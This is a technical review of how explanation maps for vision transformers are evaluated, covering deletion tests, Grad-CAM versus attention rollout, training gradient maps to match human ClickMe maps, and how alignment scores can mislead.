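Jia and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion in May 2026. They trained four kinds of model to recognise defect patterns on maps of silicon wafers. Rollout on a small vision transformer had a deletion score of 0.211, while Grad-CAM on the other three models scored between 0.432 and 0.525. Lower scores are better, so rollout appears to perform much better than Grad-CAM.

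This main comparison changes both the model and the explanation method. To separate their effects, Jia and colleagues also applied RISE to all four models and got scores between 0.091 and 0.130. Since RISE found the important pixels about equally well in every model, most of the original gap must have come from the explanation methods. RISE also did better than rollout on the vision transformer.

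In the supplementary results for the same vision transformer, rollout scored 0.221, Grad-CAM 0.492 and a random order 0.480. Over three training runs, last-layer attention averaged 0.367 and rollout 0.211, so following attention through all the layers was clearly useful here.

The Grad-CAM result is less convincing. Jia and colleagues took the gradients at the last encoder layer, which can leave the map blank in a model that classifies from the class token. The only Grad-CAM map they show for this model is blank, which they describe as expected. A blank map doesn't rank pixels meaningfully, so it would score about the same as a random one, as Grad-CAM did. They also didn't test gradient-weighted rollout. The study therefore shows that rollout can identify important pixels well, but not that it does so better than a gradient method that works on vision transformers.

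Rollout's success also did not extend to the photographs of manufactured items, where it had the worst deletion score of the four main pairings of model and method. The vision transformer used on those photographs was pretrained on ImageNet, whereas the wafer model was trained from scratch, and the task and images also differed.

### What replaces the removed pixels

A deletion test measures the effect of the replacement pixels as well as the loss of the original ones. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images and found that the methods' ranking changed greatly with the choice of replacement. They did most of this work on a convolutional network but saw the same instability in a vision transformer.

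They also proved that the problem exists even for linear models. For example, suppose the score is 3a + b, with a = 0.1 and b = 2. The gradient is 3 for a and 1 for b, so a plain gradient map ranks a first. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0.3 for a and 2 for b, which ranks b first. If the test sets inputs to zero, the second ranking is right, because removing b lowers the score by 2 and removing a lowers it by only 0.3. If the test adds the same amount of noise to either input, the plain gradient ranking is right, because noise in a changes the score three times as much as noise in b. The plain gradient measures the score's sensitivity to each input and the product measures each input's contribution, so both maps describe the model correctly.

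In the breast MRI study, Poolpol and colleagues tested the class-specific methods with several ways of replacing image patches. When the replacements were very dark, far outside the scans' normal range, the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random order scored 0.355. The dark patches apparently disrupted the model wherever they were. Attention masking separated the methods much better, with scores from 0.336 to 0.417, compared with 0.512 for a random order. The order of the top two methods, Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout, varied with the replacement, but the differences were small and their intervals overlapped each time. The researchers did not test plain rollout with the other replacements.

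Jia and colleagues' ranking of models on the wafer maps depended heavily on replacing pixels with zeros. Zero means background on a wafer map, so this is a natural way to erase a defect. When they blurred the pixels instead, rollout's score rose from 0.221 to 0.693, while the best Grad-CAM pairing rose from 0.486 to only 0.559. They suggest that blurring a compact defect leaves enough of it for the model to recognise. They give no blurred result for Grad-CAM on the vision transformer, so it is unclear whether rollout would keep its lead on the same model.

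Insertion tests look more stable, but Picard and colleagues think this is misleading. In their experiments, 80% of the insertion score built up while the images were still very different from the model's usual inputs, so a map can score well by quickly making the image look normal. In deletion tests, most of the score came from images that were still fairly ordinary.

The size of the removed pieces probably matters too. Wu and colleagues found that in the usual tests, random maps could outscore established methods, including the 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues. Their random maps gave every pixel its own value. In a model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, removing a random 10% of pixels damages practically every patch. Removing the same share using a map with one value per patch would delete about 20 whole patches and leave the other 176 intact. Scattered damage may disrupt the model's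 predictions more, even if the map contains no information about which regions the model relies on.

### Different versions of Grad-CAM and different scores

Grad-CAM's performance relative to rollout varies more than any other method's here. It did much worse than rollout in Chefer and colleagues' test, where they applied it to the class token's attention in the last layer, the best adaptation they found. It did better than plain rollout in the breast MRI study, and it was much better at locating objects in the benchmark of 13 methods, where Nishankar and colleagues took the gradients just before the last block's attention step. The different adaptations may explain part of this variation.

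Even small changes in the code can affect a method's score. Nishankar and colleagues measured Grad-CAM's sensitivity to slight image changes on ViT-B/16 as 1.94 in their main results, but as 0.27 when they used their own simplified code on 100 images. They attribute the difference to the software and the choice of layer.

The order in which pixels are removed can also reverse a ranking. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, integrated gradients was the best method when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first and the worst when the lowest-ranked were removed first. These results are compatible, because a method could be good at finding a few decisive pixels but poor at recognising unimportant ones. But a study that reports only one order would give a very different impression from one that reports only the other.

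SaCo doesn't require researchers to choose a removal order, but they must choose how many groups to use. With five groups, rollout scored 0.337 and ATTCAT, a method that combines attention with class gradients, scored 0.318. With ten groups, rollout fell to 0.245 and ATTCAT rose to 0.363. Coarse groups may favour rollout because it then only has to find roughly the right part of the image.

### Where plain input gradients stand

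Most evidence that gradients improve on rollout is about maps that combine gradients with attention or the model's internal features. The comparisons by Chefer, Su and Luo, Poolpol and Jia do not include plain input gradients.

The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues compares plain gradients with rollout on ViT-B/16. The two methods did almost equally well at placing their peak on the object, and their scores on faithfulness correlation, an uninformative metric, were also almost equal. Plain gradients had the higher faithfulness estimate, −0.050 against −0.120, but both were negative. Rollout's maps were about 30 times less sensitive to slight changes in the image. These results don't show that either map is clearly more faithful.

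Part of the weakness of plain gradients seems to be noise. SmoothGrad averages the same gradients over noisy copies of each image, and its peak fell on the object in 85% of images, compared with 65% for plain gradients. The share of the map's total value inside the object's exact outline rose from 30% to 40%, where a random map would reach 18%. The faithfulness estimate barely changed, so the cleaner maps matched the objects better but were not measurably better at showing what the model used.

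Wu and colleagues found that integrated gradients, a method closely related to the plain gradient, scored 0.165 on SaCo, below rollout's 0.245. Their test replaced pixels with the image's average colour. As the linear example shows, replacing pixels with a constant favours maps of contribution, so a plain gradient map could score poorly and still describe the model's sensitivity correctly.

All these comparisons used ordinary models, not harmonized ones. Training a model on its gradient maps can make the maps less faithful, as it did in the manipulation experiments, so harmonized models need separate deletion tests.

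## What happened to attention when a model's gradients were trained to match people?

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) asked whether image classifiers rely on the same parts of a photograph as people do. They found that the most accurate networks agreed with people less than some older ones did, and they designed a training method called harmonization to change this. They examined attention only in a short passage of the appendix.

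### The ClickMe and Clicktionary games

The human importance maps come from two games with the same basic rules. One player marks the parts of a photograph that seem important for recognising the object. The marked parts appear on a blank canvas, and a partner tries to name the object from them as quickly as possible. In Clicktionary the partner is another person, and in ClickMe it is VGG16, a convolutional network. Each pixel's value on the final map is the probability that a player marked it.

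ClickMe covers 196,499 ImageNet photographs. Clicktionary covers 200 other images, but Fel and colleagues consider its maps more reliable. Players generally marked little of the background. They preferred to mark parts of the face on animals and, on other objects, the parts that make them usable, such as the spade of a shovel. The maps record what people believe is useful for recognition, which may differ from what their visual system uses. ClickMe players may also have learned to mark whatever helped VGG16.

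To measure how well people agree with one another, Fel and colleagues randomly split the ClickMe participants into two halves and correlated the halves' maps. They repeated this 1,000 times and found a mean Spearman correlation of 0.66. They divided each model's average correlation with the human maps by this number to get its alignment score, so a score of 100% means that the model agrees with people as well as one half of the participants agrees with the other. A model could score above 100%, because the researchers compared it with maps from all the participants, which have more clicks and are therefore less noisy than maps from either half.

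### Accuracy and agreement with people

Fel and colleagues computed plain gradient maps for 84 networks trained on ImageNet, of which most were convolutional and ten were vision transformers. They chose this method because it works on every network and has no settings to tune.

DenseNet121, a convolutional network, had the highest alignment score, 38%, which corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network, classified 85.8% of the photographs correctly, but its alignment was only 22%. BagNet33 had the same alignment with an accuracy of 63%.

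Objects in ImageNet tend to be near the middle of the picture, so the average of all ClickMe maps is brightest there. As a control, Fel and colleagues used this average map as the prediction for every photograph. Only 42 of the 84 networks had gradient maps that agreed with people better than this average map did.

The decline in alignment remained when Fel and colleagues shrank the maps by factors of 4 and 16. Shrinking a 224-pixel map by 16 on each side gives a 14 by 14 grid, the same as the patch grid of ViT-B/16, so fine pixel noise in the gradients cannot be the whole explanation. Fel and colleagues suggest that the most accurate networks may have become better than people at ImageNet and use evidence that people do not, or that they may exploit shortcuts in the dataset.

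### The harmonization loss

Harmonization adds a penalty to ordinary classification training when the model's gradient map differs from the human map. For each annotated photograph, the calculation has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the model's output with respect to the pixels.
2. Make a series of blurred and progressively smaller copies of both the gradient map and the human map.
3. At each size, subtract the map's mean and divide by its standard deviation.
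4. Set all negative values to zero.
5. Measure the distance between the two maps at each size, and add up the distances.

If g is the gradient map, φ the human map, Pᵢ the copy at size i, z the standardisation, and ⁺ the removal of negative values, the full loss is

L = λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖ + L_class + λ₂ Σ θ²

L_class is the usual classification loss, and the last term penalizes large parameters θ. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two added terms.

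In an invented example at a single size, a photograph has four regions, and the model's gradients are largest on the grass:

| Region | Human map | Gradient map | Human, after steps 3 and 4 | Gradient, after steps 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.9 | 2 | 1.63 | 0 |
| Body | 0.3 | 4 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Grass | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1.34 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distance between the last two columns is 2.16. To reduce it, training has to raise the gradient on the head relative to the body and grass. Click probabilities and gradients have no common unit, so standardisation removes their scale. Multiplying all four gradients by 1,000 would therefore leave the distance unchanged. Players' clicks are imprecise, so the smaller copies let the model match the right region at a coarse scale without matching every pixel.

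Removing the negative values restricts the comparison to regions that are above average on at least one map. If grass and sky are both below average on both maps, their order doesn't affect the loss. It can still affect the alignment score, because a Spearman correlation uses the ranking of all the values.

The loss has no term for attention weights, and the training procedure does not hold them fixed. Training could therefore improve the match by changing where the model attends, how it uses the content there, or both.

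In his 2024 thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel adds a theoretical argument for training on explanations. If two models have the same gradient at every point of the input space, their scores can differ only by a constant. The proof integrates the gradient from a fixed reference image to any other image, which gives the same change in score for both models.

The theorem does not guarantee that a harmonized model will make decisions as people do, because harmonization is far from meeting the theorem's condition. Harmonization compares maps only at the annotated photographs, and two functions can have the same slope at many separate points yet differ everywhere else. Standardisation also discards the size of the gradient, and no known scoring function has the human maps as its gradients.

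### The harmonized vision transformer

Fel and colleagues harmonized a vision transformer (ViT) and three convolutional networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0. They trained on all of ImageNet's training photographs but applied the harmonization term only to those with a ClickMe map, at most about 15% of the total. Training took about a day on eight Google TPU cores. They measured alignment on validation photographs, whose human maps they had not used for training.

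The ViT improved most. Its alignment score rose from 28.7% to 72.6% (a raw correlation of about 0.19 to 0.48), and its gradient maps became much less dependent on the background. Its accuracy also rose by 4%, with no change to the architecture.

Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, list the scores of these four networks alongside ten further harmonized ones:

| Harmonized network | Accuracy | Alignment score |
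|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 72.6% |
| VGG16 | 69.3% | 61.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.5% | 52.3% |
| ResNet50 | 77.2% | 45.0% |

In MaxViT, a network that combines attention with convolutions, making harmonization ten times stronger raised alignment from 45.3% to 59.0% and lowered accuracy from 78.6% to 78.1%. In ConvNeXt, alignment stayed between 71% and 75% at every strength tested, with no clear trend. Strong alignment evidently requires little loss of accuracy, but how much alignment a given strength of harmonization produces depends on the architecture.

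It is less clear how much of the ViT's gain in accuracy comes from harmonization. For the 84-network comparison, Fel and colleagues used weights from each network's original developers, who had their own training recipes. They trained all the harmonized networks with a new recipe that included mixing pairs of photographs and softening the labels. They also retrained ResNet50 and VGG16 with this recipe but without harmonization, and both matched their published accuracy. They report no such check for the ViT.

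Harmonized networks also agreed with people better than ordinary networks of similar accuracy on Clicktionary. This is a useful second test because the maps come from a different game, in which both players were people. The harmonized networks named in that comparison are VGG16, ResNet50, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV1, not the ViT.

### Do harmonized models also decide more like people?

Two observers could mark the same region as important and still use it differently. Fel and colleagues therefore tested how much of an object people and networks need to see before they can classify it.

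They recruited 199 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them whether a picture showed an animal. The 200 Clicktionary photographs came from ten categories, including border collies, bald eagles, school buses and airliners. Each greyscale picture revealed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that Clicktionary players had marked. The revealed area started at the most important pixel and grew outwards, favouring other important pixels. Noise made by scrambling the photograph covered the rest.

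Participants saw each picture for 400 milliseconds and had another 150 to press a key, although one passage in the appendix gives a total limit of 650 milliseconds. This leaves little time for the slower feedback processes in human vision, which most networks lack. Nobody saw the same photograph at two levels of covering, because a clear view would have revealed the answer for a more heavily covered version.

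The networks classified the same pictures. Fel and colleagues counted a response as "animal" if the most probable of the 1,000 ImageNet classes was an animal. For people and for each network, they plotted accuracy, relative to accuracy on the intact photographs, against the share of important pixels revealed. The resulting decision curve shows how quickly accuracy rises with additional evidence.

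*Aligning human and machine vision*, the supplement to the conference paper, scores the match between two curves as the negative logarithm of their mean squared error. With natural logarithms, curves that differ by 0.1 at every level would score 4.6, and curves that differ by 0.05 would score 6.0.

Among ordinary networks, BagNet33 had the most human-like curve, though its accuracy was only 63%. The harmonized networks, especially the ViT, were both more accurate and more human-like. An ordinary ViT needed more of the important pixels than people did to reach the same relative accuracy. The researchers were surprised by the harmonized networks' improvement because the harmonization loss doesn't include decision curves.

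The decision curves are better evidence than the gradient maps that the model itself changed, because earlier experiments had shown that training can reshape a network's gradient maps without much changing how it uses evidence. The model's answers changed in the behavioural test, so harmonization must have altered more than the maps.

But the test is not entirely separate from the training. It reveals the regions that Clicktionary players marked, and harmonization had used ClickMe to emphasise the same kind of regions. A model that has learned to depend more on faces and less on background should do well when it sees a face surrounded by noise. The ordinary ViT may also have had a different training recipe, which could explain part of the difference.

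Ordinary networks with higher ClickMe alignment tended to have more human-like decision curves (ρ = 0.51). Including the harmonized networks raised this correlation to 0.68. For Clicktionary alignment, the correlation was 0.21 (not statistically significant) without the harmonized networks and 0.53 with them. Agreement between gradient maps and human maps is therefore at best a moderate guide to how an ordinary network behaves.

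### The attention rollout result

Fel and colleagues also compared attention rollouts from a harmonized and an ordinary ViT with the human ClickMe maps. The correlation was very slightly lower for the harmonized model (0.38) than for the ordinary one (0.393), even though harmonization had moved the gradient maps much closer to the human maps.

The researchers called this surprising and inferred that harmonization affects how ViTs "integrate visual information into their decisions rather than how they allocate attention". By their account, a change in integration produced both the new gradient maps and the more human-like decision curves.

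The same passage appears in the paper, its supplement and Fel's thesis, and none of them states whether the two figures are raw correlations or have been divided by 0.66. The project page by Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues describes the division only for the gradient maps. The two possibilities give these alignment scores:

| Map | Ordinary ViT | Harmonized ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 28.7% | 72.6% |
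| Rollout, if the figures are raw | 59.5% | 57.6% |
| Rollout, if already divided by 0.66 | 39.3% | 38.0% |

The figures are probably raw, because the passage calls them correlations and writes them as decimals, whereas the paper gives alignment scores as percentages. Whether or not they are raw, the rollout agrees with people better than the gradient map does in the ordinary ViT, and worse in the harmonized one. On either reading, the rollout score changes by at most two percentage points, compared with 44 for the gradient map. How well the rollouts agree with people remains uncertain. Raw figures would put them at nearly 60% of the agreement between the two halves of the participants, without any training on human maps.

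It is also unreported whether the ordinary ViT in this comparison was trained with the same recipe as the harmonized one. If it was not, the difference of 0.013 combines the effects of harmonization and the recipe. Linsley and colleagues later trained a ViT-B/16 with the classification loss but without the full harmonization loss. That model would be a suitable control, but they report no rollouts for it.

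The passage also omits the number of images and any measure of spread, so the difference between 0.38 and 0.393 could be due to chance. It cites Abnar and Zuidema for the method but does not describe how the code combined the heads or whether it discarded low weights, and both choices can change the ranking of the patches.

### Attacks on harmonized models

An adversarial attack makes a small change to an image that causes a model to misclassify it. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley and colleagues attacked 283 networks, 14 of them harmonized, searching for the smallest successful change to each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They measured how large the change had to be and how well its location matched the photograph's ClickMe map.

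Among ordinary networks, the more accurate ones took larger changes to the image to fool, but these changes matched the human maps less well. One of the most accurate transformers, at 89.6%, had a correlation of −0.15, so the attack tended to change parts of the picture that people consider unimportant. MixNet-L, a convolutional network with 79% accuracy, had a correlation of 0.38.

Attacks on the harmonized networks matched the human maps significantly better than attacks on any ordinary network. In one example, the attack distorted a monkey's face and left the rest of the photograph largely untouched. This closer match is partly a result of the training, because the search for an attack follows the model's gradient with respect to the pixels, and harmonization had trained that gradient to match ClickMe maps.

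The size of the image change needed to fool a model is a more independent measure, and Linsley and colleagues report that harmonization increased it. Measured as the distance between the original and altered pixels, the average change was 14.69 for a harmonized ResNet50 and 23.95 for a ResNet50 trained specifically to resist attacks, but the attack-resistant network was 14% less accurate.

### Predicting activity in the brain

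Fel and colleagues had expected harmonized models to predict neurons' responses better. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested this with recordings from two monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. They showed each monkey 14 photographs and shifted each one many times so that the neurons responded to one part after another. This produced a map of neural activity for each photograph.

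For each of 135 networks, the researchers fitted a linear model to predict the neurons' responses from the activity in one of the network's layers, then tested it on a photograph left out of the fitting. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to predict the responses less well. Six harmonized networks did significantly better than the best of the others at all three recording sites. The six included MaxViT and LeViT, which both use attention, but did not include ViT-B/16.

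These predictions depend on the activity inside a network as it processes an image, so they are evidence that harmonization changes internal representations as well as gradients. They do not distinguish changes in the attention weights from changes in the content that attention passes on. The test was also narrow, with 28 photographs and electrodes in areas chosen for their strong response to faces. The neurons responded to other objects too, but ClickMe players tended to mark animals' faces, so recording from these areas may have favoured the harmonized networks.

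### Learning new categories

The advantage did not carry over reliably to a task in which people learn from examples. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) had 91 people sort pictures between two cartoon dinosaurs with different tastes. In one version, one dinosaur liked metallic things and the other did not. Participants had to work out the rule from feedback over 120 pictures, without repeats. In a second experiment, 82 people chose between two pictures in each of 60 rounds, trying to maximize their points.

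For each of 86 networks, the researchers trained a linear model on the network's representations of the pictures (the class token, for transformers), using the same examples the participants had seen up to that point. They then tested how well the linear model's predictions matched the participants' next choices. They compared the harmonized networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture, pretrained on the same data.

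Harmonization improved the match with human choices for some networks, but not consistently. It made the networks more accurate at the tasks on average, but their representations separated the types of object less clearly and became less similar to the features that Demircan and colleagues had used to build the tasks. Two other methods for making networks more human-like, both based on people's judgements of similarity, also failed to improve the match consistently.

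Networks with higher ClickMe alignment scores tended to match human choices less well (ρ = −0.48). Demircan and colleagues suggest that agreeing with people about which pixels matter may conflict with agreeing with them about what pictures mean. Scale could also explain the correlation, because larger networks and those trained on more images predicted human choices better in Demircan and colleagues' tasks, while Fel and colleagues had found that many of the most accurate networks have low ClickMe alignment. The correlation therefore does not show that harmonizing a particular network makes it worse at predicting human choices.

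## What do two similar alignment scores show?

The harmonized ViT's rollouts had a correlation of 0.38 with the human ClickMe maps, and the ordinary ViT's had 0.393. Fel and colleagues inferred that harmonization had changed how the model integrates visual information, not how it allocates attention. Written out, the inference has five steps:

1. The rollouts of the two models agree about equally well with the human maps.
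2. The rollouts of the two models are therefore much the same.
3. The two models therefore allocate attention in much the same way.
4. The gradient maps and decision curves of the two models differ greatly.
5. The change must therefore lie in what the model does with the information that attention gathers.

Steps 1 and 4 are measurements. The other three are conclusions, and each can fail even if the measurements are right.

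### Equal scores from different maps

Two maps can match a human map equally well and still differ from each other. Suppose people rank five regions of a photograph as head, ears, legs, grass, sky. One model's map ranks them grass, head, ears, legs, sky, and another's ranks them head, sky, ears, legs, grass. Both have a Spearman correlation of 0.4 with the human ranking. Their correlation with each other is −0.3, mainly because one puts grass first and the other puts it last.

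A short derivation gives the full range of possibilities. A Spearman correlation is an ordinary correlation between ranks, so one can rescale each map's ranks to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let Y be the human map, and X and Z the two rollouts, with correlations r₁ and r₂ to Y. Each rollout is the sum of a part proportional to the human map and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it:

X = r₁Y + √(1 − r₁²) H

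Z = r₂Y + √(1 − r₂²) K

The remainders H and K also have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying X by Z and averaging over the patches removes the products of Y with H and K, which leaves

ρ(X, Z) = r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) ρ(H, K)

ρ(H, K) can be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the two alignment scores are. The correlation between the rollouts can therefore be anywhere from r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) to r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)). For one image with scores of 0.38 and 0.393, the product is 0.149 and the square root is 0.851, so the range is −0.70 to almost exactly 1. If these scores have already been divided by 0.66, the raw correlations are about 0.25 and 0.26, and the range starts at −0.87.

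*When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives this proof and adds that the expected correlation is r₁r₂, here only 0.15, if nothing else is known about the variables. The two ViTs' rollouts probably correlate much more strongly than that, but the reason to expect this is that the models have the same architecture and were given the same photographs, not that their alignment scores are similar.

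Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, worked out how strong two correlations must be to guarantee a given level for the third. If both equal r, the third is at least 2r² − 1, by the formula above. Both scores would have to exceed 0.71 to guarantee any positive correlation between the rollouts, and reach 0.975 to guarantee one of 0.9. Two halves of the ClickMe participants agree at only 0.66, and two rollouts that both matched the human map that well could still have a correlation of −0.13 with each other.

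In practice, attention maps can have similar scores whether or not the maps themselves are similar. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) trained four captioning models and compared their attention with the gaze of 49 people. The models combined two image encoders, a convolutional network and a ViT, with two text decoders, a transformer and an LSTM (an older recurrent design). For the same 200 photographs, 27 participants said what a person in the picture was paying attention to (the social task), and 22 described the scene.

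In the social task, three sets of maps had practically equal scores: 0.201 for the convolutional network with a transformer decoder, 0.203 for a centre map made by averaging people's gaze over the other photographs, and 0.206 for GBVS, an older formula that predicts gaze from contrast in the image. The GBVS maps were nearly identical to the centre map, with a correlation of 0.93, but the network's maps had a correlation of only 0.35 with it, averaged over both tasks. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which two maps are alike.

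Rank correlations also ignore how concentrated a map is. The two models with LSTM decoders spread their attention almost evenly, over the equivalent of 195 of the 196 patches, while human gaze covered the equivalent of 18 to 26. These nearly flat maps still had the highest scores of the four models, because tiny differences in weight ranked the patches in an order fairly similar to that of human gaze. Harmonization could have made the ViT's rollout much sharper or flatter without changing the score, as long as the patches stayed in the same order.

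Averaging over photographs can hide further changes. Suppose the ordinary model's rollout scores 0.76 on one photograph and 0 on another, while the harmonized model's rollout scores 0 on the first and 0.76 on the second. Both models average 0.38. But by the formula above, the correlation between their rollouts cannot exceed 0.65 on either photograph, so the rollout must have changed on both.

The difference of 0.013 between the scores may be real, in which case harmonization made the rollout slightly less like the human maps. Christian and colleagues compared their models photograph by photograph, and with 200 photographs a difference of 0.016 between two of them (0.222 and 0.206) was statistically significant.

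### The two kinds of map on one scale

The rollout agrees with people better than the gradient map does before harmonization and worse afterwards, whether the rollout figures are raw correlations or have been divided by 0.66. In raw correlations, the rollout goes from 0.20 ahead to 0.10 behind if its figures are raw, and from 0.07 ahead to 0.23 behind if they have been divided.

The harmonized ViT is far more human-like than the ordinary one when scored by gradient maps, but no more human-like when scored by rollouts. An alignment score depends on both the model and the method used to draw the maps, so it is risky to treat the rollout's score as a measure of where the model attends and the gradient map's score as a measure of everything else.

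Harmonization rewarded human-like gradient maps but not human-like rollouts, so a large rise in the gradient score alone is unsurprising. The unchanged rollout score is evidence that the model's gradient maps could become more human-like without its rollouts doing so.

Part of the rollout's lead in the ordinary ViT may come from its smoothness. When Christian and colleagues blurred their models' attention maps, every model agreed more closely with human gaze. Scores rose by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points, on a scale where 100% is the level of agreement among people. A rollout enlarged from a 14 by 14 grid is already smooth, whereas an ordinary gradient map varies sharply from pixel to pixel.

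### Agreement that comes from centred objects

ImageNet objects tend to be near the middle of the picture, so a map that favours the middle will match human maps to some extent on almost any photograph. Fel and colleagues attribute the bright centre of the average ClickMe map to the position of the objects rather than to a habit of the players. If both ViTs attend more to the middle, this will account for part of the match between each rollout and the human maps, however much the two rollouts differ otherwise.

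The scores of the 84 ordinary networks put a limit on how much centring can explain. The most human-like network had an alignment score of 38%, and 42 of the networks did better than the average ClickMe map, so that map must have scored below 38%. If the two ViTs' rollout scores of 59.5% and 57.6% are raw, centring cannot account for all of the alignment. If they have already been divided by 0.66, the raw scores are 39.3% and 38.0%, and the rollouts may have been only slightly better than a fixed map.

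Such a fixed map can score well at predicting gaze. *Human versus Computer Vision* (Sirotkina, 2026) tested six models that predict where people look, using 83 news images that 2,993 American adults viewed at home. The score was the probability that a map ranks a place someone looked at above a randomly chosen place. A map that was blank except for a bright centre scored 0.715, and the best model scored 0.692. Sirotkina then drew the comparison places from people's gaze on other images, which cancels people's general tendency to look towards the middle. The centre map fell to 0.502, close to the chance score of 0.5, while the six models scored between 0.513 and 0.543.

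The centre map's advantage depends on the images. On a laboratory collection of natural scenes, the four models trained on gaze data scored between 0.878 and 0.905 without any correction, and the centre map scored 0.828.

ImageNet is probably closer to the small object photographs that Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026) studied in *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths*. They trained a classifier that sees a picture through a series of glimpses, and compared its path across the picture with human eye movements. Always looking at the centre gave an average distance of 702 from the human paths, where lower is better, and the best of the trained versions scored 784. They recommend routinely reporting a centre baseline.

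Christian and colleagues used a partial correlation to remove the effect of the centre. If X is a model's map, Y the human map and C the centre map, it is

ρ(X, Y given C) = (ρ_XY − ρ_XC ρ_YC) / √((1 − ρ_XC²)(1 − ρ_YC²))

For GBVS in the social task, the figures above give a partial correlation, controlling for the centre, of (0.206 − 0.93 × 0.203) / √((1 − 0.93²)(1 − 0.203²)), or about 0.048, which matches the reported value. Almost all of its agreement with people therefore came from the centre. The convolutional network with an LSTM decoder kept more of its agreement, which fell from 0.241 to 0.161.

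The same calculation for the two ViTs would require the correlation between each rollout and the average ClickMe map, which Fel and colleagues do not report. Without it, we cannot rule out that harmonization moved some attention from the middle of the picture to the object, lowering the rollout's agreement on photographs with a centred object and raising it on the others.

### Marked features and gaze

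The score also depends on what the human maps record. ClickMe maps record the features people marked as useful, whereas gaze also depends on habit and on what people were trying to do. People tend to look towards the centre of an image, partly out of habit. Pan and colleagues list several proposed explanations for this tendency, including the mechanics of eye movement and learned expectations about where interesting things appear.

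Human gaze maps change with the task, even when the photographs are the same. In the experiment by Christian and colleagues, average gaze in the social task correlated at 0.658 with average gaze in the description task. A map marking the people in each picture reached 98% of the agreement among participants in the social task and 80% in the description task, while the centre map reached 74% and 94%. A researcher would therefore conclude from the social-task data that attention to people explains human gaze best, but from the description-task data that attention to the centre does.

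The centre bias varies with the task, but differently in people and models. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that people looked mostly near the centre both when searching for an object and when viewing pictures freely, though somewhat less when searching. The models' predicted fixations favoured the centre only in free viewing.

A gaze map that weights each place by viewing time, as the maps of Christian and colleagues do, also depends partly on who took part. Sirotkina found that different groups look at largely the same places but for different lengths of time. Museum visitors over 75 looked at each place about 23% longer than those aged 19 to 34.

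Dividing by the agreement among people does not make scores from different studies comparable, because studies measure that agreement differently. Fel and colleagues divide by 0.66, the correlation between two halves of their participants. Christian and colleagues divide by the agreement between pairs of individuals, which is lower (0.272 in the social task and 0.248 in the description task) because one person's gaze is much noisier than an average over many people. A raw correlation of 0.2 would therefore score about 30% on ClickMe and 74% on the social task.

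The rollout scores of 0.38 and 0.393 measure agreement with only one kind of human map, ClickMe. Harmonization may have moved the ViT's attention closer to or further from human gaze without affecting that agreement.

### Heads, layers and training

The two models could attend differently even if their rollouts were identical, because rollout averages the heads and multiplies the layers. Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025), in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, examined heads individually. They trained 36 ViTs with 4, 8 or 12 layers on ImageNet, half with standard supervised learning and half with DINO, a self-supervised method that trains a network without labels to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image.

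Yamamoto and colleagues showed the models each frame of a 77-second video that 104 people had watched while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They treated the brightest point of each head's class-token map as that head's gaze and measured how far its path was from typical human gaze. When they compared the five closest heads from each model with adults with typical development, only the 12-layer DINO models did not differ significantly. Models with the same architecture that were trained on labels were much further away.

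The match with human gaze varied greatly with depth. In the 12-layer DINO models, the typical head's attention matched gaze more and more closely from layer 1 to layers 8 and 9, and less closely after that. Most of the best-matching heads were in layers 9 and 10. A map of the last layer would leave them out, and rollout blends them with all the others.

Yamamoto and colleagues then grouped 144 heads from the best layers of the 8-layer and 12-layer DINO models by the similarity of their maps:

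| Where the heads attend | Number of heads | Match with human gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, especially the main character's | 24 | Closest |
| Whole figures | 92 | Intermediate |
| Background | 28 | Furthest |

An average over these heads would mostly show whole figures. It would stay the same if one head's attention shifted from faces to the background while another's shifted the other way, even though the class scores might change a lot, because each head has its own value vectors.

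Changing a single head has only a small effect on rollout. ViT-B/16 has 12 heads per layer, and rollout gives attention half the weight in each layer, so one head contributes 1/24 of a layer's weight. If that head redirected all its attention, at most about 4% of the rollout's weight would move. With 196 patches, that could still change the ranking of patches with similar scores, but it would not necessarily change how well rollout agrees with human maps.

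These groups may not apply directly to the harmonization experiment. Yamamoto and colleagues found the three groups in DINO models, whereas the ViTs in that experiment learned from labels. The DINO models also matched human gaze less well for animation, and even less well for nature films. The heads that attended to human faces also attended to animal faces. They focused on human faces in the video 92% of the time, compared with 65% for typical adults. This extra focus on faces is a mismatch with human gaze, but it might reduce alignment with ClickMe only a little, because ClickMe players preferred to mark the faces of animals.

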